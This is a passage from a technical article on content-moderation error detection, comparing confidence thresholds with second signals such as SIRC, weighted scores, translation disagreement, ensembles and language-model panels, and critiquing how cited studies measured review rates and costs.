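| Combined, threshold 0.60 | 3, 4, 8 | 0 | 15 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the second model catches the error on post 3 and adds two reviews, one of them a false alarm on post 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 takes posts 6 and 7 out of review and brings the number of reviews back to three. The platform then catches one more error than before with the same number of reviews, but needs seven extra model runs. It would have gained nothing if the first model had been wrong about post 6 or 7.

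### Weighted scores

An either-fires rule ignores how strongly each signal points to an error. A weighted score adds them up:

combined score = first score + λ × second score

A platform arranges both signals so that low values suggest an error, then reviews the posts with the lowest combined scores. Heng and Soh found that the simplest way to set λ is to balance the sizes of the two scores so that neither dominates. Their proof that such a sum is optimal relies on strong assumptions about how the two signals are distributed, so a platform still needs to test its choice of λ on labelled posts.

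The form of the confidence score matters when a second signal is added to it, although it doesn't when confidence is used alone. Going from a confidence of 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to c, but it moves the logit from 4.6 to 6.9. If the sum uses c, the ranking of confident posts therefore depends almost entirely on the second signal. Using the logit's distance from zero instead lets differences in confidence still affect that ranking. Temperature scaling can also change the review queue if the sum uses c, but with the logit it only changes the best λ.

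The weight can vary from post to post. The hybrid back-off method in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) mixes softmax uncertainty with the output of a probe, a small model trained to predict errors from the network's internal features. Both are first converted to ranks. The Mahalanobis distance then determines how far to trust the probe. With R now standing for the post's distance rank, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest, the weights are

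- softmax: R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise;
- probe: 1 minus the softmax weight.

The closest posts get an even mixture, and the probe has no influence on the more distant half. Distance here only reduces reliance on the probe, which may not work on unfamiliar text, and never sends a post to review by itself.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC, to use a feature-based score without losing what softmax confidence does well. With confidence c as the first score and S as the second, the combined score is

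C = −(1 − c) × (1 + exp(−b × (S − a)))

The system reviews posts with a low C. S should be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, but it doesn't need to separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia and Bouganis used two such scores: the total size of the features, and a measure of how much of them lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features. They set a to the average of S on familiar data minus three standard deviations, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation.

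The formula multiplies 1 − c, the estimated chance of an error, by a factor that grows as S falls. The table shows the minimum confidence for a post to skip review, with the threshold set so that a post with an average S needs 0.965.

| S compared with its average | Factor | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 1.01 | 0.964 |
| average | 1.05 | 0.965 |
| 2 below | 1.37 | 0.973 |
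| 3 below | 2.00 | 0.982 |
| 5 below | 8.39 | 0.996 |

This rule treats familiar posts almost exactly as the confidence rule does. Very unfamiliar posts need much higher confidence to pass, but a post with a confidence of 0.9999 would still pass if its familiarity were five standard deviations below the mean.

Simpler combinations are less robust than SIRC. If the two scores are multiplied, adding a constant to S changes how inputs are ranked, whereas SIRC keeps the same ranking because a shifts by the same amount. A poor second score also degrades a weighted sum more than it degrades SIRC. On colonoscopy images, one feature-based score did worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Combining it with another score in a weighted sum raised the share of these images that the system accepted from 14% to 45%, at a threshold that kept 95% of correct answers. Using it as the second score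 in SIRC, with softmax entropy as the first, raised the share by less than one percentage point.

In these experiments, an input counted as unfamiliar if it belonged to none of the classifier's classes. A code-mixed post is still either harmful or acceptable, so sending it to review because it is unfamiliar may be unnecessary if the classifier has already labeled it correctly.

### A small model that predicts errors

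A platform with enough labelled mistakes can let the data set the weights. For two signals, a logistic regression estimates

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ × |z| + β₂ × s)))

where |z| is the logit's distance from zero and s is the second signal. The training examples are labelled posts that the classifier did not train on, marked 1 if its label was wrong and 0 if it was right. The posts with the highest P(error) go to review. If s adds nothing, β₂ should come out near zero and the order goes back to that of the confidence rule.

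Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, train a similar model to decide when to pass an input to a second classifier. One version predicts the second classifier's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the first's. If the second is always right, this is the same target as above, but the two targets differ when labels are unreliable. Posts with random labels produce many apparent errors, so an error predictor sends them to review, although a reviewer can do no better than chance against those labels. The difference in correctness between the two classifiers averages zero on such posts, so there is no reason to use the second one.

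Questionable labels can affect a large share of the examples used to train an error predictor. For one model tested by Khan and K S, an independent labeller disputed the official label on 8 of the 20 messages counted as errors. A predictor trained on those errors would partly learn to find questionable labels. It may also fail on new kinds of posts, because the errors it learned from all came from old ones.

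### Computing and waiting time

| Signal | Extra model runs per post | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of K models | K − 1 | training and storing K models |
| T dropout samples | T | little besides the runs |
| Distance | none | storing class averages or training features |
| Different model | one | training or renting that model |
| Different version | one | producing the version |
| Trained rejector | none if it reuses the features | labelled errors and retraining |

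The delay from extra runs depends on whether they can happen in parallel. With enough hardware, the members of an ensemble can run at the same time, so each post takes only as long as the slowest member. A translation has to finish before the second run can start, so their times add up. Averages can also hide long delays for the posts that get extra checks. *DisasterRoute* had substantial delays among its slowest cases, even though its second model reviewed only selected questions.

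Alajmi and Pergola run their expensive step only on low-confidence posts. They prompt a language model to write an opinion in each of several roles, such as linguist and psychologist, and then to debate the opinions. Another step summarizes the debate, and a judge model decides. With six roles and one call per step, each debated post would need 14 calls. Skipping the debate on high-confidence posts saves money, but it also means the debate can't catch confident errors. A signal meant to find those errors has to run on the posts that the confidence rule would decide automatically, which are usually the large majority.

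A second signal is worth adding if it costs less than the errors it prevents. If an error costs $10 and the signal prevents two more errors per 1,000 posts at the same review rate, it is worth up to $20 per 1,000 posts, or 2 cents per post.

Savings on review can also pay for computation. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add the cost of running a model to the cost of human review, then choose the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. On a set of clinical audits, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. If a review cost $0.50, using Sonnet 5 would save $48 in review costs per 1,000 audits, which would justify paying almost 5 cents more per audit to run it.

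## Does a second signal beat confidence?

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues ran the confidence rule, the two-threshold rule and the disagreement rule on the same posts, which comes close to testing a second signal against confidence. The results look good for the disagreement rule, but it had information the other two lacked.

### Three rules on the same posts

The table gives results for 3,017 posts in each version. All thresholds came from clean English posts. The disagreement rule compared each code-mixed or Tamil post with its English original.

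| Posts | Rule | False-allow rate | False-flag rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-mixed | Two-threshold | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Code-mixed | Confidence | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Code-mixed | Disagreement | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |
| Tamil | Two-threshold | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |
| Tamil | Confidence | 1.2% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| Tamil | Disagreement | 0.5% | 1.4% | 67.5% |

On both versions, the disagreement rule missed the least hate speech, the confidence rule wrongly flagged the fewest acceptable posts, and the two-threshold rule needed the least review. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues conclude that confidence "does not dominate" disagreement, which is a fair reading of these rates.

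The next table shows the trade-off as total errors per 1,000 posts, assuming that 48% of the test posts were harmful, as in the development set. It includes the English results because the disagreement rule uses both the English and code-mixed versions of each post, so its result applies equally to both.

| Version used | Rule | Wrong automatic decisions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-mixed | Two-threshold | 59 | 297 |
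| Code-mixed | Confidence | 24 | 417 |
| English | Two-threshold | 55 | 138 |
| English | Confidence | 36 | 197 |
| Both | Disagreement | 25 | 355 |

On code-mixed posts, the disagreement rule made about as many errors as the confidence rule, with 62 fewer reviews. It also missed about one harmful post per 1,000 posts instead of eight, and the team considers these misses the more serious kind of error. On Tamil posts, both rules made between nine and ten errors per 1,000, but the disagreement rule needed 111 fewer reviews.

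The two versions of a post received different actions in 26.6% of the English and code-mixed pairs (95% confidence interval 25.1% to 28.1%) and in 55.7% of the English and Tamil pairs (interval 53.9% to 57.3%). The paper's text gives the first figure as 26.5%.

Of the 266 disagreements per 1,000 pairs, 208 involved a code-mixed post that the two-threshold rule was already sending to review. The other 58 led to new reviews, which prevented 34 errors, so more than half of the added reviews caught a mistake.

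A platform could instead use those 58 reviews to raise the upper threshold. Raising it from 0.800 to 0.965 would send at least 120 more code-mixed posts per 1,000 to review, about 37 of them wrongly flagged. Using only 58 reviews this way would match the disagreement rule only if nearly all of those 37 posts were in the lower half of that range. This is possible but unlikely, so the disagreement rule probably beats any threshold on the code-mixed score alone.

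### What the comparison can't settle

The disagreement rule does this well largely because the English original is in the language the classifier was trained on. On a real platform, the user writes the code-mixed post and the platform has to translate it into English. A translation can lose a slur or soften an insult, so 34 errors caught in 58 reviews is probably close to the best case.

A platform with a good translation could also classify only the translation. Based on the English results, the two-threshold rule would then leave 55 errors per 1,000 posts with only 138 reviews. Adding the disagreement rule would prevent 30 of those errors but require 217 more reviews, or about seven for each error prevented. Switching to the confidence rule on the English text would prevent 19 errors with 59 more reviews, or about three for each error prevented.

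The study doesn't show what would happen if the confidence rule on English reviewed as many posts as the disagreement rule. That would take a higher threshold and 158 more reviews per 1,000 posts. To match the disagreement rule's total of 25 errors, the classifier would have to be wrong on about 7% of those additional posts. It is wrong on 4.5% of all the posts the confidence rule decides automatically, and its error rate should be higher near the threshold, so a tie is plausible. But the two rules would probably make different kinds of errors. At its original threshold, the confidence rule on English misses about 20 harmful posts per 1,000, compared with about one for the disagreement rule. Setting the lower cutoff below 0.035 would catch some of those, but the study doesn't report how many.

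The confidence rule's symmetric cuts also put it at a disadvantage, so part of its longer queue is not due to the lack of a second signal. The disagreement rule uses the unequal cuts of the two-threshold rule, and those cuts alone sent 12 percentage points fewer of the code-mixed posts to review than the confidence rule did.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues say they did not test calibrated confidence. This omission matters less than their use of symmetric cuts, because temperature scaling would leave the review queue unchanged once they retuned the threshold, and adding a constant to the logit would be equivalent to using unequal cuts.

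Chance is not the main problem either, although the team's significance tests compare versions of the posts under one rule, not the two rules with each other. If 48% of the test posts were harmful, the disagreement rule allowed about 4 of 1,455 harmful code-mixed posts and the confidence rule about 23, a gap too large to be luck. The difference in wrongful flags, about 72 against 50 of 1,562 acceptable posts, could be borderline significant, depending on how many posts both rules got wrong.

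### A fair test

A fair test compares errors at the same review rate and gives every rule the same information. It could run as follows:

1. Collect labelled posts in the form in which users write them. If one rule uses a translation, produce it with the system that the platform would use.
2. Let the simpler rules use that translation too. Include the confidence rule on the original, on the translation and on the average of the two scores. The average needs the same two model runs as the disagreement rule.
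3. Give each rule a single control that takes it from little review to full review. For the confidence rule, this is the threshold. For the other two, it is a sequence of cut pairs chosen on development posts, from narrow to wide.
4. On separate test posts, adjust each control until all the rules review the same share, such as 20%. This step uses no labels, so it can't leak the answers.
5. Compare the false-allow and false-flag rates, then repeat at other review rates near the platform's capacity.

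The disagreement rule has a minimum review rate. Even if the two cuts meet and the review band disappears, the rule still sends reviewers every post whose two versions fall on opposite sides of the cut. A platform that can't review that many posts can't use the rule unless it ignores some disagreements.

One rule is clearly better if either its false-allow rate or its false-flag rate is lower and the other rate is no higher. If each rule does better on one kind of error, the platform has to weigh the two kinds by how much harm they do.

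The test should also use paired confidence intervals, because two rules applied to the same posts make many of the same mistakes. Suppose each rule reviews 20% of 3,000 posts, the confidence rule leaves 120 errors and a combined rule leaves 100. If they share 90 errors, then 30 posts are wrong only under the confidence rule and 10 only under the combined rule. With b and c for those two numbers and n for all posts, the 95% interval for the difference is about

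(b − c) ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

This gives 20 ± 12, so the combined rule prevents between 8 and 32 errors. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of posts would give 20 ± 29, a range that includes zero. For more complicated measures, a team can repeatedly sample the posts with replacement, recompute the difference between the rules on each sample, and take the middle 95% of the results. Both versions of a post must stay together in each sample.

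A single average over all review rates can't replace this test. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 image classifiers, using softmax confidence to decide when to abstain. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better area under the risk-coverage curve than ViT-B/32-SAM. But it could not reach 95% accuracy however many images it rejected, while ViT-B/32-SAM was more than 95% accurate whenever it answered fewer than half of them. A platform that needs 95% accuracy would choose the wrong model if it compared the areas. Galil and colleagues note that two risk-coverage curves aren't necessarily comparable unless one is better throughout.

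They also show that confidence can improve without a second signal. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, improved the ranking of right and wrong answers more than any other training method they compared. It adds work once, during training, but no extra model run per post. Kivlichan and colleagues likewise gained more from changing how they trained one model than from averaging ten models. A team should therefore compare a second signal with both its current classifier and the best single classifier it can train.

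### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Hofman and colleagues used their *probly* package to compare a plain image classifier with 23 alternatives, including ensembles, dropout and calibration methods. They measured selective prediction by accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. They also measured how often an unfamiliar image received higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The unfamiliar images were either "distant" (textures and photographs of wildlife) or "similar" (things that resembled the classifier's 1,000 classes but belonged to none of them).

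| Method | Selective prediction | Distant images | Similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.785 |

The deep ensemble had the best selective prediction, but it beat the single model by only 0.8 percentage points. Five other methods beat the single model, two tied with it and 15 did worse. Part of the ensemble's lead may come from better predictions, because Hofman and colleagues scored each method on its own answers. A platform would have to decide whether that lead justified running several models on every post.

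The single model did much worse at spotting distant images, where several methods beat it by four or five points. The Laplace approximation, which estimates how far a model's weights could vary and still fit the training data, was among the better methods for distant images but worse than the single model at selective prediction. A platform that chose it for its success with unfamiliar inputs would have been worse at sending ordinary errors to reviewers.

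These results are averages over three training runs on images with many classes, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for moderation.

Heng and Soh tested ranking more cleanly because they kept the classifier's answers fixed and changed only the order in which it abstained. On a text task, sorting Amazon reviews by rating, confidence gave an average selective risk of 12.2%, and adding a distance signal reduced it to 11.9%. On reviews that differed from the training data, adding distance reduced the risk from 13.9% to 13.6%. Distance alone did worse than confidence. On the first test, the versions that compare distances to training examples the classifier got right and wrong had risks of 12.4% and 12.7%, while the ordinary nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances had risks of 19.4% and 20.6%.

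Their results on photographs show a much larger gain, but most of it can't carry over to a binary classifier. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, average selective risk on ImageNet fell from 9.08% with confidence to 3.98% with the best combination. Most of that drop came from replacing confidence with the margin between the two highest logits, which lowered the risk to 4.83% without any distance signal. With two classes, the logit margin and confidence rank examples in the same order, so only the last step, from 4.83% to 3.98%, could have an equivalent in binary moderation.

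Heng and Soh also tested SIRC, which lowers confidence for unfamiliar inputs. It was slightly worse than plain confidence on the Amazon reviews, at 12.3%, and much worse on ImageNet with CLIP, at 16.3%. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC for inputs outside the known classes, and it had done well on those. This difference is another reason to test a signal on the kind of input it will be used on.

### More errors caught, but more cases reviewed

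Comparing systems at different review rates can make the worse one look better. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 200 cases. The court had found one in half of them.

One version of the system used the model's overall probability for each case. The other, which Saka calls fusion, had the model score every paragraph of the facts and combined the scores with formulas for accumulating evidence. Both versions then used conformal prediction to find which labels were still plausible, and decided a case automatically only if one label remained. The table gives results at a target coverage of 90%, meaning the true label should be among the plausible ones 90% of the time.

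| System | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Advantage over random review | Error rate among automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, overall probability | 49.4% | 68.5% | 19 points | 14% |
| Opus 4.8, fusion | 78.5% | 86.6% | 8 points | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, overall probability | 40.7% | 67.8% | 27 points | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, fusion | 78.4% | 87.2% | 9 points | 20% |

Fusion raised the share of errors caught from about 68% to about 87%, but it cut automatic decisions from 51% of cases to about 21% for Opus and from 59% to about 22% for GPT-5.5. Reviewing 78% of cases at random would catch about 78% of the errors, so most of the 87% came from the amount of review rather than the choice of cases.

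The advantage over random review shrinks partly because no method can catch more than 100% of errors. A better check is to give the simpler system the same amount of review as fusion. With Opus's overall probability, 7.3% of all cases were automatic errors. If the system had also sent randomly chosen automatic decisions to review until only 21.5% of cases remained automatic, automatic errors would have fallen to about 3.1% of all cases, compared with 4.7% for fusion. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 2.7%, compared with 4.3% for fusion. Adding random reviews to the simpler system would have worked better than fusion, even without using the model's probability to choose them.

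Fusion also made the predictions worse. The rates imply that, without review, the fused system would have been wrong on about 35% of cases, compared with about 23% for either model's overall probability. It escalated a larger share of its errors, but it also made more errors. All these figures are rough because there were only 200 cases, but they don't support Saka's conclusion that fusion made the language models better at identifying which cases to escalate.

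Saka then built a tuned version and tested it on 1,000 cases, using a score based on word frequencies instead of a language model. It sent 86% of cases to review and caught 96.3% of errors, 10 points more than choosing the same number of cases at random. The untuned version sent 70.9% to review and caught 72.1% of errors, barely better than random. Its automatic decisions were 85.9% accurate, although answering "violation" every time would have been right in 89.8% of these cases.

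The tuned version recalibrated the combined score and used a separate threshold for each class. It added no new source of evidence, so most of its improvement probably came from those two changes. The result supports setting thresholds carefully more than adding a second signal.

### A panel of language models

Disagreement can also come from asking a language model to judge a post from several points of view. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Nano five prompts for each of 1,000 hate-speech items. The prompts told it to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each run returned a written justification and a decision to keep or remove the post.

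They then measured how similar the justifications were and whether at least four of the five runs reached the same decision. They found the combination of similar reasons and different decisions most interesting, because the runs may have used the same evidence but weighed it differently. Human annotators disagreed more about the 127 items with this combination than about any other group.

The target was the quarter of items on which the annotators disagreed most. The table shows how often each method ranked an item from that quarter above an item from the other three.

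| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| One run's stated confidence | 61% |
| Split among the five decisions | 66% |
| Difference among the justifications | 68% |
| Decisions and justifications together | 72% |
| Model trained on 200 labelled items | 73% |

The combination did better than votes alone, and Wawer and Chudziak found a similar advantage with two other language models. When they gave all five runs the same prompt, the advantage disappeared, so it came from the different points of view rather than from running the model five times.

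This evidence concerns finding contested posts, not catching errors. The comparison also omits the confidence rule a platform would normally use. It used stated confidence, a weak baseline that did worse than label-token probabilities for every general-purpose model in Hu's tests. In Yadav's work, the ordinary uncertainty of specialized toxicity classifiers identified contested comments 65% to 77% of the time. Those were different comments, but the range suggests a single classifier might come close to the panel's 72%.

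Wawer and Chudziak don't report errors at a fixed review rate, and their groups would make it hard to set such a rate. Fewer than four of the five runs agreed on 762 of the 1,000 items. A platform that reviewed the groups in order of human disagreement could review 12.7% or 76.2% of the items, but nothing in between. To review 20%, it would need a finer score within the second group. The panel also requires five model runs per post, each with a written justification.

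### Learning from several signals

A platform can train a small model on many signals instead of choosing one second signal. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that moderate text, images and video. The moderating model answered with one of four numbers, standing for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" and "the policy doesn't settle this". The small model, a ridge regression, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

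Its inputs included the highest label probability, the entropy, the margin between the top two labels and the model's stated confidence. With four labels, the first three can rank cases differently. The two "inconclusive" answers are more useful because they indicate what kind of help a case needs. Bachar and colleagues propose sending senior reviewers the cases that lack evidence and using policy gaps to improve the guidelines.

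They also tried having the model reason step by step before answering, so that they could use the probabilities of the words in its reasoning as inputs. This inflated the model's confidence and worsened its calibration, so they left those inputs out of the main results.

Bachar and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures gave, on two datasets and with models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. This is the most direct support for multi-signal routing in moderation, but the comparison is by cost and not at equal review rates. The costs also need care. They estimated that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. With E as the cost of an error and R as the cost of a review, they chose the threshold to minimize

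E × errors trusted + (R − E) × errors reviewed + R × correct answers reviewed

Reviewing an error already removes it from the first term, so subtracting E in the second term counts the saving twice. Under this formula, review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 32%. Counting the saving once raises that threshold to 64%. A yes-or-no answer with a 64% chance of being wrong doesn't need a reviewer, because the platform can reverse it. At these costs, review would make sense mainly for inconclusive answers, which can't be reversed.

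Bachar and colleagues say that changing the cost ratio didn't change the ranking of the methods, and the double counting may not have changed it either. But double counting favours methods that send more cases to review, so a repeat of the comparison should hold the review rate fixed.

The trained model also needs labelled errors. One of the datasets had 1,500 examples, and the language models got 10% to 20% of them wrong, which gives 150 to 300 errors. A platform whose classifier gets 5% of posts wrong would need to label 3,000 to 6,000 randomly chosen posts to collect as many.

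### Choosing between them

The table is for a platform that already has a tuned confidence rule and is deciding whether to add a second signal. Where the table's recommendation is to add one, the platform should still run the test at equal review rates first.

| Situation | What to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One error rate is far below its cap | Confidence score with two cuts | Unequal cuts can shorten the queue without another model run |
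| Most errors have low confidence | Confidence alone | A slightly higher threshold already catches them |
| The platform has only a few dozen labelled errors | Confidence alone | A trained combination would have too little to learn from |
| At equal review rates, the paired interval includes no improvement | Confidence alone | The extra cost has no demonstrated benefit |
| Many posts are in a language the classifier handles badly, and good translation is available | Confidence on the translation, then a test of disagreement | Classifying the translation may remove most of the problem |
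| Confident errors are common, and another signal picks them out from correct decisions with the same confidence | Second signal | Confidence can reach these errors only by sending many correct decisions to review |
| New topics or kinds of abuse appear often | Confidence for routing, with an ensemble or distance measure to detect unfamiliar posts | Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs well may rank ordinary errors badly |
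| The aim is to find posts on which people disagree | A signal tested against human disagreement | Low confidence and human disagreement often pick out different posts |
| Errors cost far more than extra model runs, and reviewers have no spare time | Second signal, if it prevents errors at the current review rate | Even a small improvement can pay for the computation |
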